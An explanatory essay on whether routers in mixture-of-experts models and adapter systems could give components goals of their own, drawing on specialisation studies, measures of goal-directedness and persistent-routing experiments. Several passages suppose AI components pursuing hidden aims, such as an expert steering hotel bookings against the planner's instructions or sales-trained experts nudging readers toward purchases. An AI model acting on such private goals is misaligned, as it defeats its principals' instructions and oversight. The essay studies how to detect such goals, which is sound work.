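# When learned routing could give the parts of an AI system distinct goals

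## How learned routing works and what experts do today

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that divides part of its work among many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on any one input. A small learned network, the router, selects which ones run. This lets engineers add parameters to a language model without a proportional increase in the computation needed to process each word. Some systems also use a router to choose among adapters (small sets of added weights that modify a base model) or among complete models. Below, "component" means anything a router can select, whether an expert, an adapter or a complete model.

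The word "expert" suggests specialists with their own views, which raises the question of whether one component could come to pursue a goal that the others do not. The answer depends on how the router selects components and on what trains them.

Jacobs and colleagues proposed the basic form of learned routing in 1991, as Li (2026) recounts in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*. A gating network blended the outputs of several experts, all of which usually ran on every input. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues made the selection sparse, so that most experts stay idle on a given input and the model's total size no longer determines how much compute it takes to run. Kimi K2, a recent example in Li's survey, has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them for each token.

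### Inside one layer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents a token as a list of numbers, the hidden state x. An attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's hidden state separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that feed-forward network with N feed-forward networks, E_1 to E_N.

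Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the usual arithmetic. The router holds one weight vector per expert and multiplies it by x to get a score z_i. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The layer then keeps only the k experts with the highest values (top-k selection), gives every other expert a weight of zero, and adds up the results:

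y = Σ_i g_i(x) E_i(x)

Here g_i(x) is the gate weight of expert i. Some models use the surviving probabilities unchanged, while others rescale them to sum to one, as the example below does.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k = 2, and the router's scores for a token are 1, −1, 2 and 0. The softmax turns these into 0.24, 0.03, 0.64 and 0.09. The router keeps the top two, experts 3 and 1, and rescales their values to gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 3 outputs (1, 3) and expert 1 outputs (2, −1), the layer's output is 0.73 × (1, 3) + 0.27 × (2, −1) = (1.27, 1.92). Experts 2 and 4 do not run for this token. In this scheme, called token-level routing, each layer has its own router and makes a new selection for every token.

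### What trains an expert

Training starts from a loss L, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the next token. The gradient of L with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Let θ_i stand for the weights of expert i. They affect the layer's output only through the term g_i E_i(x), so the chain rule gives

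∂L/∂θ_i = g_i · (∂E_i/∂θ_i)ᵀ · ∂L/∂y

The last factor is the same for every expert in the layer, but the gate weight and the expert's internal derivative differ. In the example, the token's correction is scaled by 0.73 for expert 3 and by 0.27 for expert 1. Experts 2 and 4 have a gate weight of zero, so their gradient from this token is also zero. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that a token gives no direct gradient to an expert that the router did not select. Other tokens in the batch may still train that expert.

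All the experts therefore learn from one loss, and no term in the expression rewards an expert for being selected. The router computes its score from x before the expert runs, so the expert's weights cannot raise that score within the layer. The weights can influence routers in later layers by changing the hidden state those routers receive, but any gradient that returns through that path still comes from the whole model's training loss.

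The router learns from the same signal. With rescaled gate weights, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of a selected expert is

∂L/∂z_i = g_i · (∂L/∂y) · (E_i(x) − y)

so training raises the score of an expert whose output would lower the loss by more than the current blend does. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, point out that the update to the router's vector for an expert is a multiple of x, and so is the update to the weights through which that expert reads its input. Over training, each matched pair accumulates a record of the same tokens. In OLMoE, an open research model with 64 experts per layer, they removed the router's direction from the inputs of the selected experts, one layer at a time, while holding the selection fixed. In 15 of 16 layers the loss rose between 1.6 and 54 times as much as it did in the median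 control, where they removed some other direction that the same experts use. The router and its experts are better thought of as two halves of one learned sorting scheme than as a manager with independent staff.

### Why routers collapse, and what prevents it

Without correction, this arrangement tends to fail. Random starting weights give some experts slightly higher scores than others before any learning happens. Those experts process more tokens, get larger gradients, improve faster and so receive still more tokens, while the rest stay close to their untrained state. *Robust Experts* (2025) describes this loop in image networks, where it is also called the dying-expert phenomenon. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) shows that two experts, a softmax and positive feedback are enough to produce an abrupt jump from balanced to lopsided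 load.

The standard remedy is a second term in the loss, which *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives in its common form:

L_balance = N Σ_i f_i P_i

Here f_i is the share of selections that went to expert i in a batch, and P_i is the average softmax probability that the router gave it. With four experts used evenly, the term equals 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If two experts split all the selections and probability equally, it doubles to 2. Because f_i has no useful gradient, the term acts through P_i, pushing it down hardest for the busiest experts. A coefficient λ sets the term's weight relative to the task loss. A newer method leaves the loss unchanged and adds a bias to each expert's score, raising it by a small step when the expert has received too few tokens and lowering it when the expert has received too many.

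The balancing loss can make the router's vectors for different experts more alike. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models of a billion parameters from scratch on about 50 billion tokens, one with the balancing loss and one with the bias rule. In the three layers they examined, the vectors had an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.57 to 0.63 under the balancing loss, compared with 0.13 to 0.32 under the bias rule. This happens because the loss sends a gradient to every router vector on every token, including the vectors of unselected experts. The balancing loss also spread the load less evenly. Its busiest expert carried 53% more than the average load, compared with 8% more under the bias rule. Both methods discourage lasting dominance by one expert, since they penalise an expert for taking more than its share of tokens.

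### Three scales of routing

Discussions of goals are usually about systems that act, and we need three terms from reinforcement learning to describe such systems. A policy is the rule a system uses to turn what it observes into an action. A reward is a number that scores how well the system did, and training adjusts the policy to get more of it. An episode is one complete run of a task, from the first observation to the last action.

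A language model's tokens can count as its actions. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with each answer as an episode. The experts shared one reward for the whole answer, which trained every expert that the answer's tokens passed through. Jin and colleagues also describe a case where two experts produce the same vector for an input and have equal gate weights. The model's token probabilities are then identical whichever expert the router picks, so the output doesn't show which one was used, but only the selected expert learns from the token.

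Routers operate at three scales, and what the components have in common shrinks as the scale grows.

| Scale | What the router selects | How long the selection lasts | What the components share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Experts within a layer | One token in one layer | Attention, the hidden state, the output layer and the training loss |
| Stretch of an episode | An adapter, or a set of experts that stays fixed | Many steps, up to a whole episode | Usually the base model and the record of the task so far; the objectives may differ |
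| Whole model | A complete model | A query, a turn or an entire task | Sometimes only the text that passes between them; weights, data and objectives may all differ |

A token-level expert does not have a policy, because it maps one vector to another partway through a computation, and the remaining layers must run before there is an action. A complete model has a policy before any router selects it. An adapter that stays active for a hundred steps falls between these cases, since it needs the base model to produce any action but can influence a long sequence of them.

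### What current experts specialise in

Researchers have disagreed about what the experts in language models specialise in. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes two views. Reports on OLMoE and on DeepSeek's models found experts that favoured broad domains such as biology or computer code. The 2024 papers on Mixtral (Jiang and colleagues) and OpenMoE (Xue and colleagues) reported that experts responded mainly to particular tokens or to syntax.

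Herbst and colleagues argue for a position in between, that experts act as fine-grained task specialists. They took every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, and collected the 20 passages on which it changed the hidden state most. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each expert from those passages, and a second model used the label to predict which passages had activated the expert. Most labels scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language, another completes phrases after a conjunction, as in "boots and the like", and a third responds to the administrative geography of Iran. To check that the labels described the experts' causal effects, the team wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. On most of these sentences, the target expert ranked among the top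 eight contributors to the predicted word. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it in 80% of cases.

A label based on an expert's strongest effects may miss its other functions. To study what gets an expert selected, Lasy and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state with a few active features from a large set. They found the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection and grouped them by meaning. An expert with one coherent domain would have all 20 in one cluster, while chance would spread them over about 16.6 clusters. The average was 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They suggest that unrelated functions can share an expert with little loss because they seldom come up together, and that load balancing adds to the effect by scattering the tokens of one topic across many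 experts. An expert with many unrelated functions seems poorly suited to holding a single aim, even if its strongest effects fit a clear label.

The view that experts specialise by domain is partly right, though. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored individual neurons inside the experts of six models by how much each contributed to the output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Among the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text, two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74%, compared with 15 to 24% for samples from different domains. Each domain's top neurons are spread across experts that also serve other domains, but some experts hold more than their share, and the router tends to send that domain's tokens to them. A separate analysis of training found that most of this organisation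 formed during pre-training and the first round of fine-tuning. Later stages, including preference training, left the ranking of neurons almost unchanged. The ranking measures only how much each neuron contributes, so the model's behaviour could still change considerably in those stages, but the division of labour seems to come mostly from learning to predict and imitate text.

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits badly with the picture of many narrow specialists. The team sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains and recorded the routing weights in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each layer, a "standing committee" of a few experts, two to five in the layers they tabulate, ranked near the top whatever the subject. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed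 experts took 70.5% of the routing weight. These experts handled words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while technical vocabulary went to a changing set of other experts. For each of the three layers they highlight in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, suppressing the committee in that layer alone reduced the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%.

A small group of experts that is always active could be a candidate for a lasting agent within the model, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The team acknowledges that it did not suppress an equal number of other experts for comparison, so the drop may partly reflect the damage that any such removal would do. The team also read the routing weights at the last token of each question by default, and multiple-choice questions tend to end alike. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) explain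 that a router must give similar scores to similar hidden states because it is a linear map, and they confirmed this in five models. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an examination question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading them, but the patterns diverged once the model began to write its answer to the question. Some of the committee's apparent permanence may therefore result from measuring the routing at the end of the question.

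The individual expert may also be the wrong unit to examine. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) follows 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and finds that single experts respond to unrelated things. A token's path, the sequence of experts it passes through across layers, does distinguish a colon in a Python type annotation from one that introduces a list or separates hours from minutes. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) likewise reports paths that specialise in punctuation, people's names or verbs of speech. A path is more coherently specialised than any single expert on it, but it lasts for only one token.

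## What it would take for a component to have its own goal

A component's goal is an outcome that its behaviour keeps promoting when circumstances change, and that can differ from what other components promote. A speciality, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, is not enough to give an expert a goal, because it describes how the expert handles an input rather than what its behaviour brings about.

To apply this definition, we need a stated range of circumstances and something to compare the component with. Let c be the component, c₀ a neutral replacement that picks among the same outputs at random, and R a set of circumstances. The outcome O is a goal of c over R if

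P_e(O | c) > P_e(O | c₀) for every circumstance e in R

where P_e is the probability of O in circumstance e while the router and the other components stay the same. R must include cases in which different actions lead to O, and O must lie outside the component's own output.

Suppose a key is behind either the left or the right door, and a sign shows which. Random choice finds the key half the time, whichever door it is behind. A component that always opens the left door does worse than that when the key is on the right, so finding the key is not its goal. A component that follows the sign does better than random choice in both cases, so finding the key counts as its goal. Two components have distinct goals if, in some circumstance, their goals call for different actions.

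### What can look like a goal

In a travel-booking agent, one component might usually take over to choose the hotel, and the bookings might keep going to the same chain. The component may simply have the skill of filling in that chain's booking form, and would fill in a competitor's equally well if the task required it. It may have a mode of behaviour, such as accepting the first adequate option, which favours the chain only because of how the search results are ordered. Or it may have a context-triggered habit of clicking the link at the top left of the page, in which case it would book a different chain if the page layout changed.

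An assigned subgoal is harder to tell apart from a goal of the component's own. If the agent's planner has chosen the chain because the traveller collects its loyalty points, the component may search a rearranged page for the chain, or try another website when the first one fails. It is promoting an outcome, but as part of a larger plan, and it should stop when the plan changes. If it keeps steering bookings to the chain after the planner asks for the cheapest room, we have reason to think it has a goal of its own.

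### When does a system have a goal?

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whether a component has its own goal depends on which kind of explanation best predicts its behaviour. We take the physical stance when we predict a falling stone from the laws of physics, and the intentional stance when we predict a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises Dennett as claiming, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that a system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle.

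Dennett's view allows part of a network to have a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network reacts to each board position without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" describes its play far more briefly than a list of its weights. An expert can therefore have a goal even if it simply maps inputs to outputs. The difficulty is finding a goal that predicts the expert's output better than a plain description of its function does.

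Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into a calculation. They start with even odds that a system is an agent or a "device". Device descriptions map recent inputs directly to outputs, while agent descriptions name an outcome and assume that the system mostly takes the best action for it. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent and device descriptions assign to the observed behaviour. The team tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent descriptions made its path more than 900 times as probable as the device descriptions did. When it followed the walls, the calculation favoured a device, even though an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid walls.

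In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The calculation classed it as an agent only when the agent descriptions allowed for a change of goal. Someone watching a routed system could see the same pattern whenever control passes between components with different goals. With four possible goals, the penalty for a switch at step t is about ln(t + 1) + ln 4, or 6.0 at step 100. With four possible moves, explaining one step perfectly gains at most ln 4, or about 1.4, over a random guess. A goal adopted at step 100 would therefore have to last at least five steps to outweigh the penalty. With more possible moves, each step would provide more evidence and fewer steps would be needed, but brief goals are generally harder to establish from behaviour.

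*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so it can mistake an accidental effect for a goal. A rock might happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is in the right one with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75, and going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese were instead in the left square with probability 0.9, going right would succeed only 30% of the time, and an agent that knew about the change would switch to going left.

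The same approach can identify an assigned subgoal. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that cares only about cheese stops adapting to how slippery the floor is. In the hotel case, the equivalent test is to end the loyalty scheme, give the component that information, and see whether it still favours the chain.

On this account, most trained policies are not agents by themselves. Once their weights are frozen, they do not adapt to a change in what their actions do, although retraining would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the policy together with its training process as the agent. An expert's training process minimises the loss of the whole model, so the agent includes more than the expert. A complete language model with frozen weights could still be an agent by itself if it changes its behaviour after reading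 that circumstances have changed.

Their procedure also gives a way to count agents. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, an actor picks the action that a critic rates highest, and the critic is trained to predict the reward accurately. The procedure counts two agents because the two parts optimise different quantities, but it counts only one if the same system is described more coarsely. When a human and a robot share one objective, it merges them into a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. The same rule would assign all the outputs of experts trained on one loss to a single agent.

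MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They measure how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given outcome than by guessing at random:

MEG(π) = max_m E_π [ Σ_t ( ln m(d_t | s_t) − ln(1/n_t) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. π is the policy, d_t is its action at step t, s_t is the information it has, and n_t is the number of actions available to it. The model m ranges over policies that pursue the outcome with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

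Two of their results matter for components. If a system's actions cannot affect an outcome, its score for that outcome is zero. With a flexible enough set of candidate goals, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for producing its own actions. Saying that an expert "aims" to output the vector it outputs is therefore uninformative, so the definition above excludes the component's own output.

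MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an intermediate result screens off a system's decisions from the final outcome, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the final one. So while the travel planner's instructions stay the same, a component that wants the hotel chain for its own sake can look just like one that was told to book it. The score also applies only to the conditions tested. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could distinguish true goals from spurious ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach, changing the agents' environment and giving them tasks with several goals, and also looks for evidence in their internal representations.

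Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its behaviour fits all three descriptions until someone tests it in a situation that distinguishes them. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that when several agents influence one another, calculating each one's goals quickly becomes intractable. The problem of description is real, which is why the definition includes an outcome and a range of circumstances, and a claim that a component has a goal is incomplete without them. Mutual influence is less of an obstacle inside a network, because an experimenter can freeze every other component while testing one.

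### Four conditions

These accounts suggest four conditions to check.

To have its own goal, a component must be able to influence the system's actions. Without this influence, it cannot promote any outcome, and its goal-directedness score is zero for every outcome. The influence can be indirect or partial, but to count as a subagent, a component needs enough control to pursue its goal in practice.

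Only some goals require information to be retained over time. AlphaGo's policy network needs no memory because the board shows the state of the game. A component could likewise rely on a transcript or on the state of its environment. But it does need some information about the circumstances that determine the right action. If those circumstances are no longer visible, the component or another part of the system has to retain that information.

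A training signal that favours one outcome helps but isn't strictly necessary. A model trained only to imitate people could learn to pursue an outcome because the people it imitates do so. Programmers can also write a goal into a component by hand. Some process should explain why the behaviour tracks the outcome, since otherwise the match may be accidental. If we know what a component was rewarded for, we can judge some goals more likely than others, but we still can't be sure which one it learned.

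A component can share a goal with other components, but its goal is distinct only if it promotes different outcomes from theirs. For example, two copies of a chess program on the same team both promote winning, so they do not have distinct goals. Components that share a goal may still act differently because they have different information or abilities, so different actions alone do not show that their goals differ. The evidence has to come from situations where the components have the same information and comparable abilities but still favour different outcomes.

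### Do token-level experts meet them?

The case against goals in ordinary experts has four premises, and each invites an objection.

1. An expert does not choose actions, because the later layers must still run before the model produces a token. Even selection by the router guarantees little, since Herbst and colleagues note that a selected expert may output a vector near zero. The objection is that one expert can still tip the balance on a token, and a single token, such as "approve" or "deny", can be an important action. That is correct, so this premise shows only that experts usually share control.

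2. An expert works on one token at a time and keeps no record of its own. In Qwen3-30B-A3B the router selects about 6% of a layer's experts for each token. With an even load, an expert would run on about 60 tokens of a 1,000-token answer. Against this, attention lets the expert use a history that it does not store. AlphaGo's policy network also starts afresh at each move. But when that network plays alone it makes every move for its side, while other experts handle most of the tokens between one expert's turns.

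3. Training favours no outcome that belongs to one expert, since all the experts share one loss. However, they learn from different tokens, so they might still learn different proxies, meaning stand-ins that usually go along with success. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how a policy can look narrower than its reward. They widened the rewarded area in a small grid from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, but its score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy kept heading for the nearest rewarded squares. A shared loss therefore does not guarantee shared goals. For token-level experts the possibility seems remote, since each correction depends on the combined output of all the selected experts, and the specialities that researchers have found are operations on text.

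4. Experts differ in the inputs they handle, and this does not show that they promote different outcomes. The dispute over domains and tokens, which Zhou and colleagues take up, is about inputs on either view. One could object that two experts may push the same token in opposite directions, one towards "Sure" and the other towards "Sorry". Opposing contributions are common in neural networks, though, and occur between neurons inside a single expert. They would indicate opposing goals only if each expert kept pushing towards its own result when different wording was needed to achieve it.

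The third premise is the weakest, because it relies on inferring what an expert learned from what its training rewarded. Together, the premises make goals in token-level experts unlikely but do not rule them out. The studies of specialisation described earlier do not settle the question either, because they examined what experts respond to and contribute without changing which outputs led to which outcomes. A goal could also be spread across many experts, but it would then belong to the model as a whole.

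Some people on online forums have compared experts to the agents in *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky's 1986 book, which describes the mind as a large collection of simple interacting processes. In one exchange, the person who suggested the comparison withdrew it after another user explained that an expert is a small network that performs one step of computation. The comparison still has some merit as a description of modular structure. Herbst and colleagues tested 12 models on 58 concepts and found that single neurons inside experts generally identified a concept more accurately than single neurons in ordinary feed-forward networks. But Minsky's agents have no minds of their own, so resembling them would not give experts goals.

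### Four test cases

We could test whether the expert that closes brackets in LaTeX has the goal of producing well-formed documents by asking the model for an exercise in which students must find a missing bracket. Closing the bracket would spoil the exercise. If the expert still makes the closing bracket more likely, it has a context-triggered habit. If the router stops selecting it, or its contribution changes with the instruction, it looks more like a skill that the rest of the model uses when needed. An expert whose contribution tracked well-formed documents even when the closing symbol changed would be a better candidate for having its own goal, but a speciality in closing brackets gives no reason to expect this.

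An expert that is active when a model refuses a harmful request seems more promising, because preventing harm is at least an outcome. But Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) conclude in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that refusal is spread unevenly across the architecture and does not depend on a single mechanism. An expert active during refusals might therefore detect dangerous words, produce apologetic phrases or do something unrelated that tends to happen at the same time. A useful test would be a request where refusing causes the harm, such as a question about what to do after someone has swallowed bleach. If the expert still favoured the language of refusal, it would be showing a habit rather than a goal of preventing harm. If its contribution shifted towards first-aid advice, and did so across many different cases, the claim that it promotes safety would deserve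 more attention.

An adapter that explores is a harder case. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a router that selects an adapter to generate the action at each step, based on the current observation, the history of actions and the task's goal. Suppose one adapter came to handle the search for a missing object. It would have influence and access to history, but its apparent goal might just be part of the task. To test this, we could show it where the object is and keep it selected. If it goes straight to the object, exploring was a means to the shared goal. If it keeps visiting unseen rooms, it may have a goal of reaching new places, or just a fixed exploratory mode. Blocking the usual doorway would help distinguish the two, because an adapter with that goal should look for another way in.

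A separately trained safety model can meet all four conditions. Suppose it reads the full record of a task, can block or replace the main model's actions, and was trained to prevent harm, while the main model was trained to finish the task. The two would then have different training signals, which would favour different actions in some situations. The safety model's freedom to choose its actions also matters. A classifier that scores one message at a time resembles a thermostat, which Dennett considers the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance. A model that can choose among several interventions can be tested further. If we disable its veto and it finds another permitted way to prevent the same harm, a goal of preventing harm explains its behaviour better than a fixed rule about blocking messages.

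### Producing a difference or preserving one

The safety model would keep its objective if someone removed the router, because the model's own training made that objective distinct. But a router can help produce distinct goals by changing what each component learns. It can also select among components that already differ, or preserve an existing difference by leaving one component in charge long enough for its goal to affect events.

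*Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (2026) includes an unusually clear case of selection. In one experiment, 16 adapters trained for 3,000 steps while a fixed rule bypassed the router and sent each domain to its own four adapters. The experimenters then froze the adapters and gave the router new random weights. The router only had to learn a division of labour that already existed, and even before it learned anything, it performed much closer to perfect assignment than to a uniform baseline. The adapters differed in domain and not necessarily in goals, but a router that reliably picks the component with the right goal may likewise have played no part in making that component different.

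*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) keeps sets of experts in place over time to reduce the delay of loading new ones. This makes routing more persistent without giving the experts separate objectives. More persistent routing could give an existing difference between experts more time to affect behaviour, though longer control during training might also change what the experts learn.

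The phase-aware system is more ambiguous because its router and adapters can shape each other during training. It was designed partly to send learning updates from different phases of a task to separate sets of weights, so the router could make the adapters differ, although they may all still serve the same task. To test this, an experimenter could start with identical adapters and train them on the same reward, once with the learned router and once with random assignment. After training, the experimenter would switch off the router and have each adapter control the system in the same situations. If only the adapters trained with the learned router promoted different outcomes as circumstances changed, the routing would have helped to produce the difference.

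## Routing that keeps one component in charge

Token-level routing gives an expert very little time to affect events. Several teams have built routers that keep the same component, or group of components, in charge for many steps. They did this to save memory or make learning easier, not to study goals, but their experiments are still relevant to whether longer control alone gives components different aims.

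### Options and the price of switching

The usual way to describe long-lasting control is the options framework, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh published in 1999. An option is a way of behaving that can last for many steps. It has three parts:

- The initiation set, I, contains the states in which the option may start.
- The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in state s while the option is running.
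- The termination function, β(s), gives the probability that the option stops on reaching state s.

A household robot might have an option for fetching a cup. The option can start whenever the gripper is empty. Its policy drives the robot to the cupboard and picks up a cup, and β, the probability of stopping, is 0 until the robot holds the cup and 1 afterwards. A separate policy over options then chooses what to run next. That policy acts as the router, and each option's policy is a component. The definition doesn't require an option to have a goal, so spinning on the spot until the battery runs low is also an option.

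Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup showed in 2016 how a system can learn both the policies and the termination functions from reward, with a method called option-critic. Harb and colleagues added a cost for switching, η, a year later. Let Q(s, ω) be the future reward to expect in state s if option ω carries on, and V(s) the future reward to expect if the router chooses afresh. Training raises the chance of stopping when the following quantity is positive and lowers it when the quantity is negative:

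V(s) − Q(s, ω) − η

With η = 0.02, an option worth 0.50 should continue if a fresh choice is worth 0.51, because the gain of 0.01 is less than η. It should stop if a fresh choice is worth 0.53.

If the router always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q in that state, so V(s) − Q(s, ω) is never negative. Without the cost η, training would then never make an option last longer, and options would tend to shrink to single steps. The engineer who sets η therefore largely determines how long a component stays in charge.

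### Holding a set of experts in place

Shen and Henderson, in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, first measured how often ordinary models change experts. They recorded the active experts in gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B on chat, code, science, mathematics and text in six languages. The average switch rate was between 0.94 and 1.00 in every case, so the set of active experts in a layer changed at almost every token.

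They then added a small controller to each of the 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b. In their system an option is a list of 16 of the layer's 32 experts. The ordinary router still picks four experts for each token, but only from the list, and the controller decides at every token whether to keep the list or draw up a new one. The reward for a generated token a is

r = ln p_original(a) − ln p_trained(a)

where the two probabilities come from the original model and from the model in training. On average this reward reaches its maximum, zero, when the two models assign the same probabilities. The same reward trains the controllers, the routers and a set of low-rank adapters on the experts and attention.

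With η = 0.02, the switch rate on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, fell from 58.6% to 4.1% of tokens, and accuracy fell from 71.5% to 64.0%. The starting rate is lower than 94% because a token counts as a switch only when it needs an expert outside a retained list of 16. Doubling η cut the switch rate to 1.2% and accuracy to 55.0%. Lists of eight experts worked much worse, with 27.5% accuracy and a 9.2% switch rate.

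Shen and Henderson trained each configuration once and tested it on 200 questions per benchmark, so each score has a margin of error of about six or seven points. The loss of accuracy at η = 0.02 is probably real, since two other benchmarks showed drops of 7 and 8 points. A model restricted to a fixed list of the most frequently used experts scored only 53.5% on MATH, but it received no further training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the ability to switch contributed.

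The lists persist to save memory, and this gives no component much control. At a switch rate of 4.1%, a list lasts about 24 tokens, or roughly a sentence. Each layer also switches lists on its own schedule. With 24 layers, about one list changes at every token on average, and if the layers switched independently, all 24 lists would stay the same at a given token only 37% of the time. Within each list, the four active experts can still change from one token to the next. The reward also trains every list toward the same target of reproducing the original model.

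Making all the tokens of a document share one pool of experts during training can produce groups of experts that work on their own. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a model this way on a trillion tokens, with 128 experts per layer. The router averages its probabilities over the document and forms the pool from the experts with the highest averages, then picks eight experts from that pool for each token. The size of the pool varies at random between documents. Training uses no subject labels, and its only loss on the text is next-token prediction.

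EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point when the team kept only the 32 experts most relevant to a subject, and by about 3 points when they kept 16. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture and data lost about 10 points with 32 experts and about 15 with 16. On MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%, the ordinary model dropped from 42.4% to 24.6% with 16 experts, while EMO dropped from 42.8% to 39.9%. The team also grouped tokens by how each model's router treated them. The ordinary model's groups included prepositions and forms of the verb "to be", while EMO's included medicine, film reviews and American politics.

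An EMO subset can generate text without the other experts, as long as it keeps the shared parts of the model. That makes it a better candidate for a component with its own policy than any single expert in an ordinary model. But specializing in a subject doesn't imply pursuing an outcome, and the medical and political subsets both learned to predict text. The group that the team labels business, marketing and e-commerce is a more interesting case because sales copy is written to sell. Experts that learn mostly from it might come to steer readers towards a purchase whatever the task. The experiments on EMO measured accuracy and routing, so they didn't test for this.

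### Four adapters in a simulated house

*Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to putting one component in charge of actions. Its main system combines a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter language model with four adapters. Only the adapter that generates an action learns from the task reward for that step. The router learns from the same reward, with an added penalty for switching. The router's input includes the last five actions and observations, and removing this history lowered the success rate by 4.6 points. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (Wong, 2026) found a similar benefit from memory in small artificial routing tasks.

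The team tested the system on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which the agent has 50 steps to complete a task such as heating a potato. They compared several ways of assigning the steps to adapters.

| Routing | Switches per episode | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | About 45 | 85.7% |
| Trajectory-level: one adapter chosen at the start, with few later changes | About 3 | 88.5% |
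| Random switching | About 8.4 | 90.6% |
| A new adapter every five steps | About 8 | 92.2% |
| Phase-level: learned switching | About 8.4 | 93.8% |
| No routing: a single adapter as large as all four | 0 | 91.4% |

For token-level routing, the count is the number of steps in which the adapter changed at least once while generating the action.

Phase-level routing did best, but it beat choosing an adapter every five steps by only 1.6 points, or about two of the 140 test tasks, so good timing seems to explain only part of the gain. The trajectory-level result matters more for goals, because that version gives an adapter the most control by leaving it in charge for the whole episode. Trajectory-level routing did no better than a single small adapter, which scored 88.3%, and worse than the single large one. On these tasks, an engineer who wanted the best performance would have no reason to use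 it.

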